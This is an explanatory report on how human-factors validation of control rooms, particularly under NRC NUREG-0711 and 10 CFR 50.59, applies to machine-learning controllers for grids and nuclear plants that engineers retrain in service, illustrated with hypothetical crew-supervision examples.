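# Human-factors validation of AI controllers that are retrained in service

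## What are human-factors validation and controller retraining?

Human-factors validation tests how well people and equipment work together. Operators work through realistic situations with the displays, procedures and automation they will use on the job, and observers judge whether people and equipment together keep the process safe. The nuclear industry has a formal version called integrated system validation, in which representative crews run scenarios on a faithful simulator of the control room. A controller is software that acts on a power grid, pipeline or plant, or that tells operators how to act. If engineers built it by machine learning, its behaviour comes from data, and they can retrain it by fitting a new version to newer data offline and then installing that version in place of the old one. Retraining is hard to reconcile with validation because it keeps replacing the controller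 that was tested.

In a hypothetical case, an electricity transmission company tests its crews in a simulator in January with a new AI for voltage control. The crews notice when the controller makes a bad move, and they take over in time. The company puts the controller into service, and its engineers retrain it every month on the latest grid data. By early July, after five updates, the crew on shift is supervising the sixth version. The screens, alarms, buttons and procedures are the same as in January, but nobody on the shift has practised taking over from version six. It may well be a better controller than version one, but the company hasn't checked whether the crew is still good at supervising it.

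### What crews do

A crew is the group of operators on shift who supervise the process and can take over from the controller. They see and act on the process through the human-system interface, which consists of the displays, alarms and controls.

One job of transmission grid operators is to keep the voltage everywhere on the grid within a set band. They do this largely by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying more reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) lists the usual tools: generators with adjustable voltage settings, capacitors and similar devices that operators switch in and out, and transformers that can change their ratio under load.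 Some of these respond automatically to local measurements, but the paper describes voltage control as mainly the job of human operators.

Grid operators can have little time to act. An expert panel identified gaps in voltage and reactive power control among the many interacting causes of the blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators. Power Magazine describes one of those gaps. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, were available but idle as the voltage rose, partly because some had been disconnected minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Operators had to decide manually to reconnect them, and they did not have time.

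Nuclear crews watch far more variables on a single plant, follow written procedures and respond to alarms. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and counts the operators as part of it. He notes that operators often read alarms as a pattern, to get an overview of the plant, rather than one at a time. Pipeline crews start and stop pumps or compressors, set pressures and open or close valves, often for equipment hundreds of kilometres away, and have to judge whether a falling pressure means a leak or only a pump that has stopped. (Pipeline companies also use the word "controller" for the person at the console. The software is the thing that engineers retrain.)

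### The operator's mental model

Engineers can test a voltage controller without operators by replaying thousands of grid situations through it and counting how often the voltages end up inside the band. This count doesn't measure whether operators would spot the failures, which depends on what they expect.

An operator's mental model of a controller is their working expectations about what it will do, where it is reliable and what its mistakes look like. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025), which has co-authors from the grid companies RTE and TenneT, describes this model as knowledge of the AI's capabilities and limitations. The paper lists it alongside the operator's mental models of the process, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how colleagues' decisions depend on one another.

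An operator's mental model of conventional equipment can be nearly complete. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission point out in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that reactor operators can memorise logic circuits and readily see when one malfunctions. Operators trust their instruments because they are predictable and because a second instrument will usually reveal a faulty one. A neural network has no such circuit to memorise, so operators must learn how it behaves largely by watching it.

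Those habits can be quite specific. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented Grid Mind, a voltage controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator. Thayer and Overbye rebuilt the experiment on the same small test network. Their controller could set five generators to five voltage levels each, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible actions. With every line in service, it used only two of these actions across all the test cases and brought all voltages into the band every time. When the researchers took one line out of service in each case, its success rate fell to 83.8%. If its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action, or cycled through the same few, until the run ended.

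An operator who sat beside this controller for a month would learn that it uses two settings most often and that they should take over if it starts repeating itself. Retraining could change both which settings it uses most and the sign of trouble, without changing the engineers' score of 83.8%.

Retraining can make a controller more accurate and still leave the crew catching fewer of its errors. In an invented example, the January controller acts wrongly 20 times in 1,000 disturbances, always when a line is out of service. The crew knows this, watches closely during outages and catches 18 of the 20, so two bad actions take effect. The July version acts wrongly only ten times in 1,000 disturbances, but on sunny middays, when the crew has learned to leave the controller alone. The crew catches three, and seven take effect. A test of the software alone would show that errors had halved, even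 though the number taking effect on the grid had risen from two to seven.

Researchers have seen the same effect outside control rooms. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) deals with people who decide when to follow an AI's recommendations. In its running example, a doctor has used such a system for a year and learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. An update that makes the system more accurate overall can still lower the pair's performance if it introduces errors where the user has learned to rely on it. The setting is simpler than a control room, where several people share the work and the process continues while they decide. But the effect requires only that a machine stop behaving as its user expects, as a retrained controller does for its crew.

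### Three roles for a controller

How much a change matters to the crew depends partly on what the controller may do without them.

A controller that only advises might propose switching in a reactor at a certain substation, and an operator then decides whether to do it and carries it out. The GridOptions tool, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room, has this role. A controller that acts with approval prepares an action and executes it once an operator consents. A controller that acts alone adjusts the equipment continuously, while the crew monitors it and can step in.

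Other sources divide the scale differently. In Leyli-abadi and colleagues' middle mode, the human and the AI can both make decisions and act on the same task, and each needs to know what the other is doing. This is looser than a request for consent. The three nuclear regulators use two broad regions, one where the AI assists human decisions and one where it makes the decisions under human supervision or with little intervention. They observe that people may have less time to respond to a fault as autonomy grows.

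The roles also differ in how a crew would discover that an update had changed the controller. If the controller only advises, changes in its behavior appear on the screen one proposal at a time, before anything happens to the grid. If it acts alone, the first sign may be a voltage that is already at the wrong level. Advice still carries risk, because an operator who has accepted the last 300 recommendations may accept the next one without much thought. Pressing an approval button can become a reflex in the same way. Controllers that act alone raise a further difficulty, since Bye treats it as an open question whether people who have only monitored for a long time can still intervene when they must.

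### Four ways a controller can change

A frozen controller keeps the same learned parameters (the numbers set by training) for as long as it is in service, and its owner replaces it rarely, perhaps during a larger upgrade. It is the easiest kind to test. Bye notes that engineers can to some extent confirm that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it in many ways like ordinary deterministic software. Diao and colleagues say that their controller adapts to changing loads and to changes in the network's layout. A frozen controller can do that too, because its fixed rule produces different actions from different measurements.

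Under scheduled retraining, the rule changes at each update and stays fixed in between, as with the invented company in July. In principle, each version lasts long enough for a crew to practise with it. But updates may come so quickly that version five is running before anyone has arranged simulator sessions for version four.

With online learning there isn't even the pause, because the controller changes its own parameters while in service. At the end of a shift, a crew may hand over a slightly different controller from the one it received. A simulator test then describes the controller as it was on the day of the test. The three nuclear regulators write that for AI systems that change their behaviour in response to feedback, "previous performance confirmation can quickly become obsolete."

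In the remaining case, a vendor replaces a model that a company's controller is built on, such as a language model that drafts advice or a general forecasting model. The company's own code, screens and procedures can stay the same. Depending on the contract, the company may have little say over when this happens. The change can also be larger than a monthly retraining, because the new model may differ from the old one in design as well as in its data.

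Real installations can combine these. A frozen voltage controller that takes its load forecasts from a model retrained monthly will behave differently after each update, even though the controller itself is unchanged.

### Why engineers retrain: data drift

Controllers are usually retrained because of data drift. The three nuclear regulators define this as when the original data no longer represent the data the system receives in operation. They distinguish it from model drift, in which the model no longer faithfully represents the phenomenon it is supposed to describe. The two often occur together on a grid.

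Rooftop solar, for example, changes the conditions a controller has to handle around noon. Panels supply houses directly, so less power travels over the transmission lines. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce more reactive power than they consume, so voltages rise, while fewer large generators may be running to absorb the surplus. A controller trained when the lines were busy at noon was trained on conditions that no longer hold.

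Australia shows how fast this can happen. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources* (2026) reports 1.8 gigawatts of new rooftop solar in the first half of 2026, including about 480 megawatts in April, the strongest month on record. Households also added about 233,000 batteries under a federal subsidy programme in the same six months. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reports that by September, grid demand in one state had dropped to 2 megawatts, with rooftop solar providing 99.9% of supply. Historical data contained no such day, so a controller would not have been trained for one unless its engineers had simulated it.

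Drift can also change direction. In the eastern Australian market, daytime demand from the grid rose in the second quarter of 2026 even though rooftop solar output was 6.9% higher than a year before, according to the market operator's report, AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026). Home batteries charging at midday, along with industry and data centres, added more demand than the panels took away. Demand after sunset fell as the batteries supplied people's homes. Engineers who had corrected an old controller for solar alone would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

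Frequent retraining can improve forecasts of electrical load. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) compared a model retrained every month with one trained once a year, using data from a German transmission area and from 200 local feeders. The monthly model forecast better on both, which they attribute to newly installed appliances and changed consumption. The result shows why engineers will want controllers that are retrained monthly, but it does not show that such controllers would run a grid better, because a forecasting model does not operate equipment. The computing time will not deter engineers, since one training run for the transmission area took under twelve minutes on a single graphics processor.

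Some drift can be handled without retraining. *SolarBoost* (2025) separates the amount of installed solar capacity from the way a unit of capacity responds to the weather, so its forecasts can follow growth in the number of panels without changing the learned response. This works when engineers know in advance which quantity will drift, but the example of the midday batteries shows that they may not. Retraining also has risks, including overfitting (learning the quirks of the latest data) and new biases, both of which the three nuclear regulators mention.

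### The question

The validated baseline is the controller version last tested with crews, which is version one in the invented case. The question is which later versions the evidence from that test still applies to.

The evidence "holds" for a later version if what engineers know about its differences from the baseline justifies predicting that similar crews, with the same training, interface and procedures, would pass the same test with that version. Re-validation, which means repeating all or part of the test, would settle this directly, so the question is when a company can responsibly do without it.

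Validation cannot credibly cover all later versions of the controller, because one could have learned to do the reverse of what crews expect. It is also not credible that it covers none, since even an update that left every action unchanged would then need a new crew test. Freezing the controller does not solve the problem, because the grid keeps changing. By July, the January controller may be making mistakes it never made in the simulator, on days unlike any in the January scenarios.

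Two features of the July case complicate the comparison. First, each version may differ little from the one before it, while version six differs greatly from version one. Checking each update only against its predecessor could pass all five and miss the cumulative change, so version six has to be compared with the validated baseline. Second, the operators' mental models have changed to some extent along with the controller since January, because they have spent five months working with the intermediate versions. Most of that experience comes from routine days, when nobody needed to take over.

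## What does a nuclear control room validation prove?

In the hypothetical case, the January test is the company's only direct evidence that its crews can supervise the controller. How well that evidence still applies in July depends on what this kind of test can show. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this out in detail for control rooms. Section 11.4 of its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which engineers usually call NUREG-0711, gives the criteria its staff use to judge a validation. The criteria are guidance, not law, and the company applying for the licence runs the test itself.

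Integrated system validation comes near the end of the design process. The company first checks on paper that operators have every display and control their tasks require, and that these follow human-factors guidelines. It brings in crews only after fixing the significant faults it finds. A team that had no part in the design then runs the test.

### Choosing what to test

A company can't test every way a plant could go wrong, so it tests a sample. The scenarios have to cover plant conditions from ordinary start-ups and shutdowns to failed sensors, lost displays and accidents worse than the plant's design assumes. They also have to cover what operators do, and the NRC's list of tasks includes monitoring an automatic system that is important to risk and taking over manual control from automation. The method therefore already covers the supervision of machines, and a company could apply it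 to a learned controller without inventing a new kind of test.

Some scenarios should go beyond the written procedures. The NRC's example is a steam generator tube that ruptures while the radiation monitors that would reveal it are out of action. The operators can see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so they have to reason from their knowledge of the plant. A crew whose AI controller makes an unfamiliar mistake is in a similar position, but it may not understand the controller as well as it understands the plant.

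The work should also be hard in realistic ways. Some scenarios give the crew too much to do at once, and others have a burst of signals after a long quiet period. A crew that supervises a reliable automatic system spends most of its time in quiet periods. To avoid a biased sample, the company should not favour textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to set up on the simulator, or scenarios it expects to go well.

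Each scenario then becomes a script that specifies the starting state, the series of failures and their triggers, the number of staff, the data to record and the end point. A member of the test team plays the people outside the control room, such as the grid dispatcher on the phone, using prepared answers. The script and prepared answers let a second crew face the same scenario as the first. With a learned controller, the script would also have to specify the controller version, because otherwise the two crews might work with different versions.

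### The simulator and the crews

The simulator has to look, sound and respond like the real control room. It includes controls that no scenario uses, because they can still affect how operators use the ones beside them. Background noise and the delay before a reading reaches the screen should also match. The plant model behind the displays must be accurate enough to produce the readings the real plant would. A simulator that meets the industry's standard for operator training is one acceptable choice. The company checks all this before the first test run.

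The people at the controls must be representative of the plant's own operators, so instructors and engineers cannot stand in for them. The participants should vary in experience and age as the real staff do. The company should avoid using members of the design team, operators who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews with a reputation for being good. It must also consider different staffing levels, including the minimum.

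*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), a study for the NRC that developed detailed criteria for these tests, describes how assigning scenarios to crews can go wrong. If a weak crew gets all the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets all the hard ones, both may pass, and nobody will find out whether the weak crew would have failed the hard ones. Random assignment doesn't reliably prevent this when there are only a few crews, so the company has to balance the scenarios deliberately.

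### Training to a plateau

Before the test, participants receive much the same training as the plant's operators, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. The NRC says the training should bring them to "near asymptotic performance", meaning that their performance does not change significantly from trial to trial. The company should test for this before the validation starts.

O'Hara and colleagues explain that people learning a new system improve quickly at first and then more slowly, until further practice makes no difference. A crew that is still improving quickly will make mistakes that an experienced crew would not, so the company might reject a sound design. The crew's results may also improve from one scenario to the next only because it is still learning. Once more practice no longer helps, differences between runs are better evidence about the control room and the scenarios.

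This rule depends on equipment staying the same long enough for people to learn it. In a hypothetical example, a crew takes 90 seconds to notice a wrong action by its controller in the first practice session, then 62, 50, 45, 43 and 43 seconds in the next five. The crew has stopped improving, and the validation records about 43 seconds. Then a new version of the controller makes different mistakes, and the crew's time rises to 70 seconds. If the crew practices once a month and a new version arrives every month, its time may never get back to 43 seconds, and the validation would then describe a level of skill that no crew on shift has.

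Rare errors make the plateau harder to reach. The January controller in the earlier example acted wrongly in 20 of 1,000 disturbances, or one in 50. A crew that practised ten disturbances per session would meet a wrong action about once every five sessions. The crew's handling of ordinary disturbances could be stable long before the crew had learned to catch the controller's mistakes. Instructors can speed up this learning by inserting mistakes deliberately, but they have to know which mistakes the installed version makes.

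Strictly, the rule applies to the crew's performance, not the equipment, so crews would meet it even with a changing controller if they practised with several versions and performed equally well with each. Whether they can do this with a learned controller has to be tested by experiment, because the nuclear criteria assume a final design.

### Scoring the runs

O'Hara and colleagues argue that checking whether the plant stayed within its safety limits is not enough, because skilled operators can often make up for a bad design, though under heavy workload and stress that they may not be able to sustain. The company therefore also measures how operators carry out their tasks, how much effort the work takes, and their situation awareness, which is how well their understanding of the plant matches its actual condition.

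The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why operators need to understand the state of the plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the level in a connected tank read high, so the operators concluded that the system had too much water. In a test with an AI controller, evaluators would also have to check whether the crew knows what the controller is doing and whether its actions are right, even in runs that end well.

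Each measure needs a criterion. Some criteria come from engineering analysis, such as the time limit for starting a pump. Others come from comparison with existing control rooms or from expert judgement. The company also has to specify which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result.

A narrow pass is weak evidence. The NRC tells companies to allow a margin of error because performance may vary slightly more in service than it did in the test. Suppose a crew has ten minutes to reverse a wrong action. Eight crews that take about four minutes give much stronger evidence than eight that take about nine, although every crew passes. O'Hara and colleagues assume that performance is unacceptable until the design is shown to be acceptable, so a small or noisy set of data counts against approval.

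The NRC calls a problem found during the test a "human engineering discrepancy". If a pass/fail measure reveals one, the company must resolve it before the design can go ahead. The company must also consider minor discrepancies together, since several could add up to a serious weakness. O'Hara and colleagues accept a short test of the repair for a minor defect with a known cause. If the defect is more serious or not fully understood, they want the company to repeat the validation.

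### Validations at real plants

NuScale, which designs small reactors, wanted to run 12 of them from one control room with only six licensed operators. It first tested this staffing plan. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each ran three demanding scenarios over two weeks in August 2016, and the NRC audited one of the weeks. The integrated system validation that followed used three crews and 12 full-scope scenarios (NuScale, 2020). NuScale hired the operators for it in December 2017 and trained them much as it would a class of licence candidates. It submitted the results in March 2019, 15 months after hiring them.

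A plant can pass validation with known faults. In a validation of a new turbine control system, Idaho National Laboratory found that the crew clearly achieved its objectives and had sufficient situation awareness. Some jobs, such as testing valves, went better than with the old system. The evaluators also found discrepancies, but when they sorted these by possible consequences, none fell into the most serious category.

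The NRC reviews the company's method and results and may watch the test runs, but it does not repeat the test itself. When NRC inspectors examined Westinghouse's validation work for four new reactors at the Vogtle and V.C. Summer sites, they found no violations.

Validation and regulatory review take time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* covers tests in the week of 20 February 2023, for a plant that wanted to replace its analogue safety controls with a single digital protection system. The NRC approved the change, along with the use of automated operator aids, on 2 January 2026 (*Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2*, 2026). A controller updated monthly would have changed 34 times between those two dates, although the NRC's review covered much more than the crews, so the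 interval doesn't measure how long human-factors testing takes.

### From a few crews to years of operation

According to O'Hara and colleagues, no test can prove that a design will always perform acceptably. They compare a design to a scientific theory, which can survive attempts to refute it but cannot be proved. After a thorough attempt to make the control room fail, a company can say at most that the test did not invalidate the design.

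To predict from a simulator test how the real plant will perform, the company needs a "logical and defensible inference", and O'Hara and colleagues set four conditions for one. The simulator, people and scenarios must represent the real ones. The measures must capture what matters for safety. The test procedure must not distort the results, as it would if the instructions hinted at what was coming. Finally, the data must lie far enough inside the limits to support a conclusion about runs that nobody has observed.

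O'Hara and colleagues treat the plant and the interface as constants, which the simulator only has to copy accurately to represent the real system. Operators and events vary, so the company has to sample them, and the sample must include the differences that are likely to affect the result. A retrained controller doesn't fit this scheme because it is equipment that changes. An accurate copy of the January version does not represent the July version, and the company can't sample future versions as it samples operators because those versions do not exist yet.

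O'Hara and colleagues do consider one change after the test. If the plant changes the qualifications it requires of operators, the operators who were tested may no longer represent those on shift. The same reasoning applies to an AI controller, though a company can retrain one far more often than it changes its hiring rules.

Simulation also limits what the company can predict. A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to happen, so it watches more closely than it would on an ordinary night. It also has no power production to protect. At the Davis-Besse plant in 1985, an operator held back from using a cooling method that the procedures called for, which would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and shut the plant for a long clean-up. Using that method in a simulator has no such consequences. For crews that supervise a controller, the extra alertness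 is probably the bigger problem, because catching a rare mistake depends on attention. A simulator test is therefore likely to overstate how many mistakes crews would catch in service.

### How much can eight crews prove?

O'Hara and colleagues doubt that formal statistical methods for choosing a sample size will work for these tests, and they leave the number of crews to judgement. A standard statistical calculation, which is not from the NRC's guidance, shows that the number of passes can prove little by itself.

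Suppose that each trial is independent and fails with the same probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 8 independent crew trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 31%. With no failures in 24, it is about 12%. If the true failure rate were 31%, crews would succeed in all eight trials only one time in 20. Eight successes are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 31%, but poor evidence that it is low, because a control room in which crews failed one trial in ten would still get through eight trials without a failure 43% of the time. The company would need 299 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%.

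Real trials are not independent, because the same crew runs several scenarios. If NuScale's three crews had each run and passed all 12 scenarios, there would be 36 successful runs. Treating them as independent gives a bound of about 8%. At the other extreme, if a crew that passes one scenario would pass them all, the 36 runs contain no more information than three, and the bound is 63%. The correct bound would lie somewhere between these two, but three crews are too few to determine where.

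These percentages refer to scenarios like those in the test, not to the chance of an accident on a given day. The company chose the scenarios for their difficulty, and they rarely occur in service. It did not draw them at random from everything that could happen, so the formula does not apply to kinds of event that the sample left out.

Specialists know that the method is unsettled. OECD NEA (2021) reports that five experts ranked 11 topics by their importance to regulatory review and the urgency of the need for guidance, and put integrated system validation first. Boring and Lau (2015) write in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms* that regulators require conclusive results on operator performance, which the available methods may not always provide. They suggest a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

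The conclusion therefore also rests on engineering argument. If the tested crews had six minutes to spare, engineers have reason to expect that a slower crew would cope too. Crews that managed the hardest combinations of failures should also manage milder ones that nobody tested. The paper checks show that the necessary information is on the screen, and the accident analysis shows how much time there is to use it. Together, these arguments can justify much more confidence than eight passes alone.

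Some of them are weaker for a learned controller from the start. Generalizing from hard cases to milder ones assumes that engineers can tell which cases are hard. For a learned controller, which cases are hard may depend on its training data as much as on the state of the grid. Thayer and Overbye's voltage controller, for example, did worse with a single line out, a condition that grid operators deal with routinely.

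### What has to stay fixed

The nuclear method implies a list of things that must stay the same for a validation result to keep applying. The row for the controller extends that method to learned software.

| What must stay the same | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| The process | The simulator's model has to respond as the real plant or grid does. |
| The interface | Even slight changes in what operators see, or how they see it, can affect their performance. |
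| Procedures and staffing | Crews passed with particular instructions and a particular division of work. |
| The controller's behaviour | Crews learned when it makes mistakes, what these look like and how long they have to respond. |
| The pool of operators | The crews in the test have to represent the people now on shift. |
| Training | Operators on shift need the stable performance that the test crews had. |
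| Operating conditions | The scenarios cover a certain range of events and no more. |
| Safety limits | A response time that was fast enough in the test must still be fast enough. |

Freezing the controller protects only some of these, because the process and the operating conditions change anyway.

Most of the equipment on this list rarely changes in a nuclear plant. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes a further review step, in which NRC staff verify that the control room as built conforms to the design that passed. Separate criteria cover later modifications and the monitoring of operators in service. Inspectors can check a finished control room against its design because they can look up the details of both, such as the position of a switch or the wording of an alarm. Comparing two versions of a learned controller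 requires comparing their behavior across far more situations than anyone can list.

The engineering argument applies to a new version only if that version behaves like the old one in the ways the argument depends on. Suppose that the January controller's typical mistake was to disconnect a shunt reactor when the voltage was already high. The voltage then climbed slowly, an alarm sounded, and the crew had ten minutes before equipment began to trip. All eight crews reversed the mistake in about four minutes. Now suppose that when version six makes a mistake, it disconnects three shunt reactors at once, and the crew has only three minutes. The January measurements are still accurate, but they now show that the crews would be too slow. If version six made the same mistakes in the same situations and only chose better settings the rest of the time, the argument would still hold, because the crew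 would still have about six minutes to spare.

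## Which plant changes call for a new validation?

Nuclear plants also change in service, though slowly. Companies replace ageing equipment, rewrite procedures and switch from analogue to digital controls, and each time someone must decide whether crews need a new test. The NRC bases this decision on how the change affects operators' work, so its criteria can apply to a retrained controller as well as to a new panel.

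A hypothetical pressurised water reactor shows how this would work. Heat from the reactor boils water in steam generators, and a neural-network controller regulates the feedwater that replaces what boils away. If the water level falls too low, the reactor shuts down automatically. When version one of the controller made a mistake during the validation, the level fell slowly enough that crews had ten minutes to take over before the shutdown, and they needed about four.

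The engineers have since retrained the network on recent operating data. Version two has new weights (learned parameters) but the same screens, alarms, controls and procedures. It keeps the level closer to its target on average, but when it makes a mistake, it cuts the flow sharply and leaves the crew only three minutes to respond. The engineers don't know this, because their tests measure only the average error.

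According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), real plants were using AI only in applications unrelated to safety, and US nuclear rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. A plant that wanted to retrain a controller would therefore have to fit the update into rules for other kinds of change.

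### Three reasons to test again

The NRC expects an integrated system validation for any modification that may change the operators' tasks or the demands of those tasks, for example by making the process faster, decisions more complex or the workload heavier. It also expects one if the modification may interact with the interface or procedures in a way that worsens performance. A company may not need the validation if the operators' tasks change only slightly and it can reasonably expect little or no effect on workload and the likelihood of error.

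Version two doesn't change the crew's tasks, which are still to watch the water level and take over when something goes wrong. But it changes the demands of the takeover, which the crew must now complete in three minutes instead of ten. It may also meet the third criterion, because the engineers set the low-level alarm for mistakes that develop slowly. An alarm that used to sound with eight minutes left might now sound with two.

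The NRC wants validation tests to cover every aspect of performance that a plant modification affects, "even when the HSIs are not modified" (HSIs are human-system interfaces, such as screens). In the paper checks before the test, a company that changes a plant system but not its displays should likewise identify any new demands for monitoring and control and assess whether the existing displays meet them. The NRC's criteria therefore already cover a controller whose behavior changes while its screens stay the same.

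The new test can be smaller than the original because its scenarios need to cover only the tasks that the modification involves. The plant could limit them to feedwater mistakes, alone and combined with other failures. The scenarios should also test for negative transfer, in which habits that suited the old equipment cause errors with the new. For example, a crew used to having ten minutes to respond may finish another job first.

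Engineers sometimes retrain a controller because a crew test exposed a problem. The NRC says a company should generally check a repair with the method that found the fault, and make sure the repair has not introduced new faults. For this kind of update, that means another crew test, even if the software tests look good.

The exception for minor changes is the weak point. Version two's mistakes develop three times as fast as version one's, but an engineer can't tell that from the new weights. An engineer who sees the same screens and a smaller average error could reasonably expect the new version to have little effect on the crew. Engineers therefore have to run both versions through the same faults before they can apply the criteria properly.

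### Many small changes

Each monthly update may look minor by itself. In the same guidance, the NRC compares making large modifications during one shutdown, spreading them over several, and making many small ones. Small modifications disrupt operations least, but they can affect the plant unexpectedly. Equipment installed at different times may also work inconsistently, leaving operators unsure how each piece functions. Operators may also lack training on the changes because no single change seems to justify it, which is a likely problem when a controller is retrained monthly.

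The NRC's remedy is to require that each small modification meet a clear operational need and follow a human-factors programme that keeps old and new equipment consistent. Neither criterion sets a point at which accumulated small changes require a crew test. A company could satisfy both at every update and still end up with a version six that no crew has been tested with.

The NRC is stricter about large upgrades that take several shutdowns. Between shutdowns the plant runs in an interim configuration, part old and part new, which can last a whole refuelling cycle. The company has to analyse the operators' tasks in each interim configuration and provide procedures and training for it. If those tasks affect risk enough, the company should also validate the configuration with crews.

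This is a better model for a controller that engineers keep retraining, because every version is temporary. If the feedwater plant followed it, each version would get its own task analysis and training, plus a crew test if a failed takeover would be serious. However, the NRC had in mind an upgrade with a few stages and a final design. A plant that retrained its controller monthly would have to repeat the analysis 12 times a year indefinitely.

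### Monitoring instead of repeating the test

Once a plant is running, the NRC "does not intend that licensees periodically repeat the validation". It does require assurance that the validation's conclusions remain valid, which licensees provide by monitoring operators' performance throughout the plant's life. These positions are compatible for a conventional control room because the equipment stays much the same between documented modifications. The main thing that can deteriorate unnoticed is the operators' skill, which licensees can check without repeating the whole validation.

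The monitoring programme should show whether operators can still complete important actions in time, and whether changes to interfaces, procedures or training have interfered with their existing skills. It should track performance after each modification and detect a decline before it threatens safety, for example by observing crews during their regular simulator training. Actions that matter more to safety should get more attention. If performance falls, the company has to find the cause and correct it.

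Simulator monitoring would detect the problem with version two only if the simulator ran version two. If it still ran version one, crews would keep correcting slow mistakes in four minutes, and the records would show no decline.

Observing the crew in service avoids this problem but produces little data. In the earlier invented grid example, the July controller acted wrongly in ten of 1,000 disturbances. If the grid had 100 disturbances a month, the company would expect about one wrong action before the next update. A miss by the crew would prove little, because crews had also missed one in ten of the January controller's mistakes. Monitoring can detect a decline in crew skills over years, but it is too slow for a controller that changes every month.

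### Does the regulator see the change?

NRC staff can apply their criteria only to changes that reach them, and many do not. A US nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a company make certain changes to its plant and procedures without prior approval, and the company itself decides which changes qualify.

The company first screens the change by comparing it with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. If the change does not adversely affect any function described in the report, the company can go ahead. Otherwise it answers eight questions in a fuller evaluation. Four concern whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions. Two concern new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. The other two concern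 the limits on barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods of safety analysis. If any answer is yes, the company needs a licence amendment, and the NRC reviews the change before it takes effect.

None of the eight questions mentions operators. Operator performance can still affect the answers, because a controller's mistake may lead to a loss of feedwater if the crew doesn't take over in time.

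For software, companies follow *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), also known as NEI 96-07, Appendix D. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote it after companies had applied an earlier version inconsistently. The NRC endorsed it, with additions, in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*.

A plant should screen a retrained controller even if the retraining is routine maintenance, because the new version fails in a different way from the old one. Retraining is meant to restore accuracy lost to drift, much as recalibration restores a sensor, but a technician calibrates a sensor against a known correct reading. No such reference exists for what a neural network should do in every situation. NEI also counts changes to software and data as digital modifications. It warns that replacing one digital device with another may not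 be an equivalent replacement, because behaviour, response times and failure modes can differ.

The screening could still reach either conclusion. NEI does not treat new software as adverse by default, and leaves the company to justify its conclusion with engineering evidence. For a relatively simple modification, that evidence can include a limited scope, a simple internal design, comprehensive testing and a long operating history. The feedwater update has a limited scope, but a neural network is hard to test comprehensively, and version two has no operating history. A company that retrained monthly would never have more than a month of experience with the version in service.

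NEI's examples of potentially adverse changes include adding or removing a dead band, a range of small deviations that a controller ignores. Retraining can do either unintentionally. If version two has learned to ignore small drops in water level, for example, it has in effect acquired a dead band. Because no engineer added it deliberately, no one would know to assess it unless testing revealed it.

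NEI's division of the work creates another gap. Companies assess software as part of the plant and the human-system interface as part of its procedures. The procedures assessment also covers the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes. A company might skip that assessment because the interface has not changed, and then nobody would compare three minutes with ten.

NEI expects a human-factors evaluation to consider what operators might do or fail to do after a change, but there has been doubt about how well this works for mental errors. *Comments on NEI 96-07, Appendix D, Draft Rev. 0, Dated 4/4/16* (2016) includes the objection that it was unclear how screening would deal with operators' confusion after a change to the interface or control system. NEI revised the draft several times before 2020, but a company still has to recognise that new weights could confuse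 a crew.

Whether the plant needs approval for version two depends partly on what its safety report assumes. If the report relies on operators to restore feedwater within a certain time, a careful screening would catch the update. If it relies only on the automatic shutdown, the update could properly pass even if the crew can no longer supervise the controller, because the crew's takeover is not part of the safety argument. That may be the right result for nuclear safety, since the shutdown protects the reactor whatever the crew does.

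### How closely the NRC reviews a change

*Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) gives NRC staff a method for matching the depth of a review to the risk. It covers plant changes that affect what operators have to do, including actions that the plant's safety analysis relies on. Reviewers aim to determine whether operators can perform the action reliably when they need to.

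Reviewers first estimate how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk. An action with high risk importance gets a detailed human-factors review, one with medium importance gets a shorter review, and one with low importance gets little or none.

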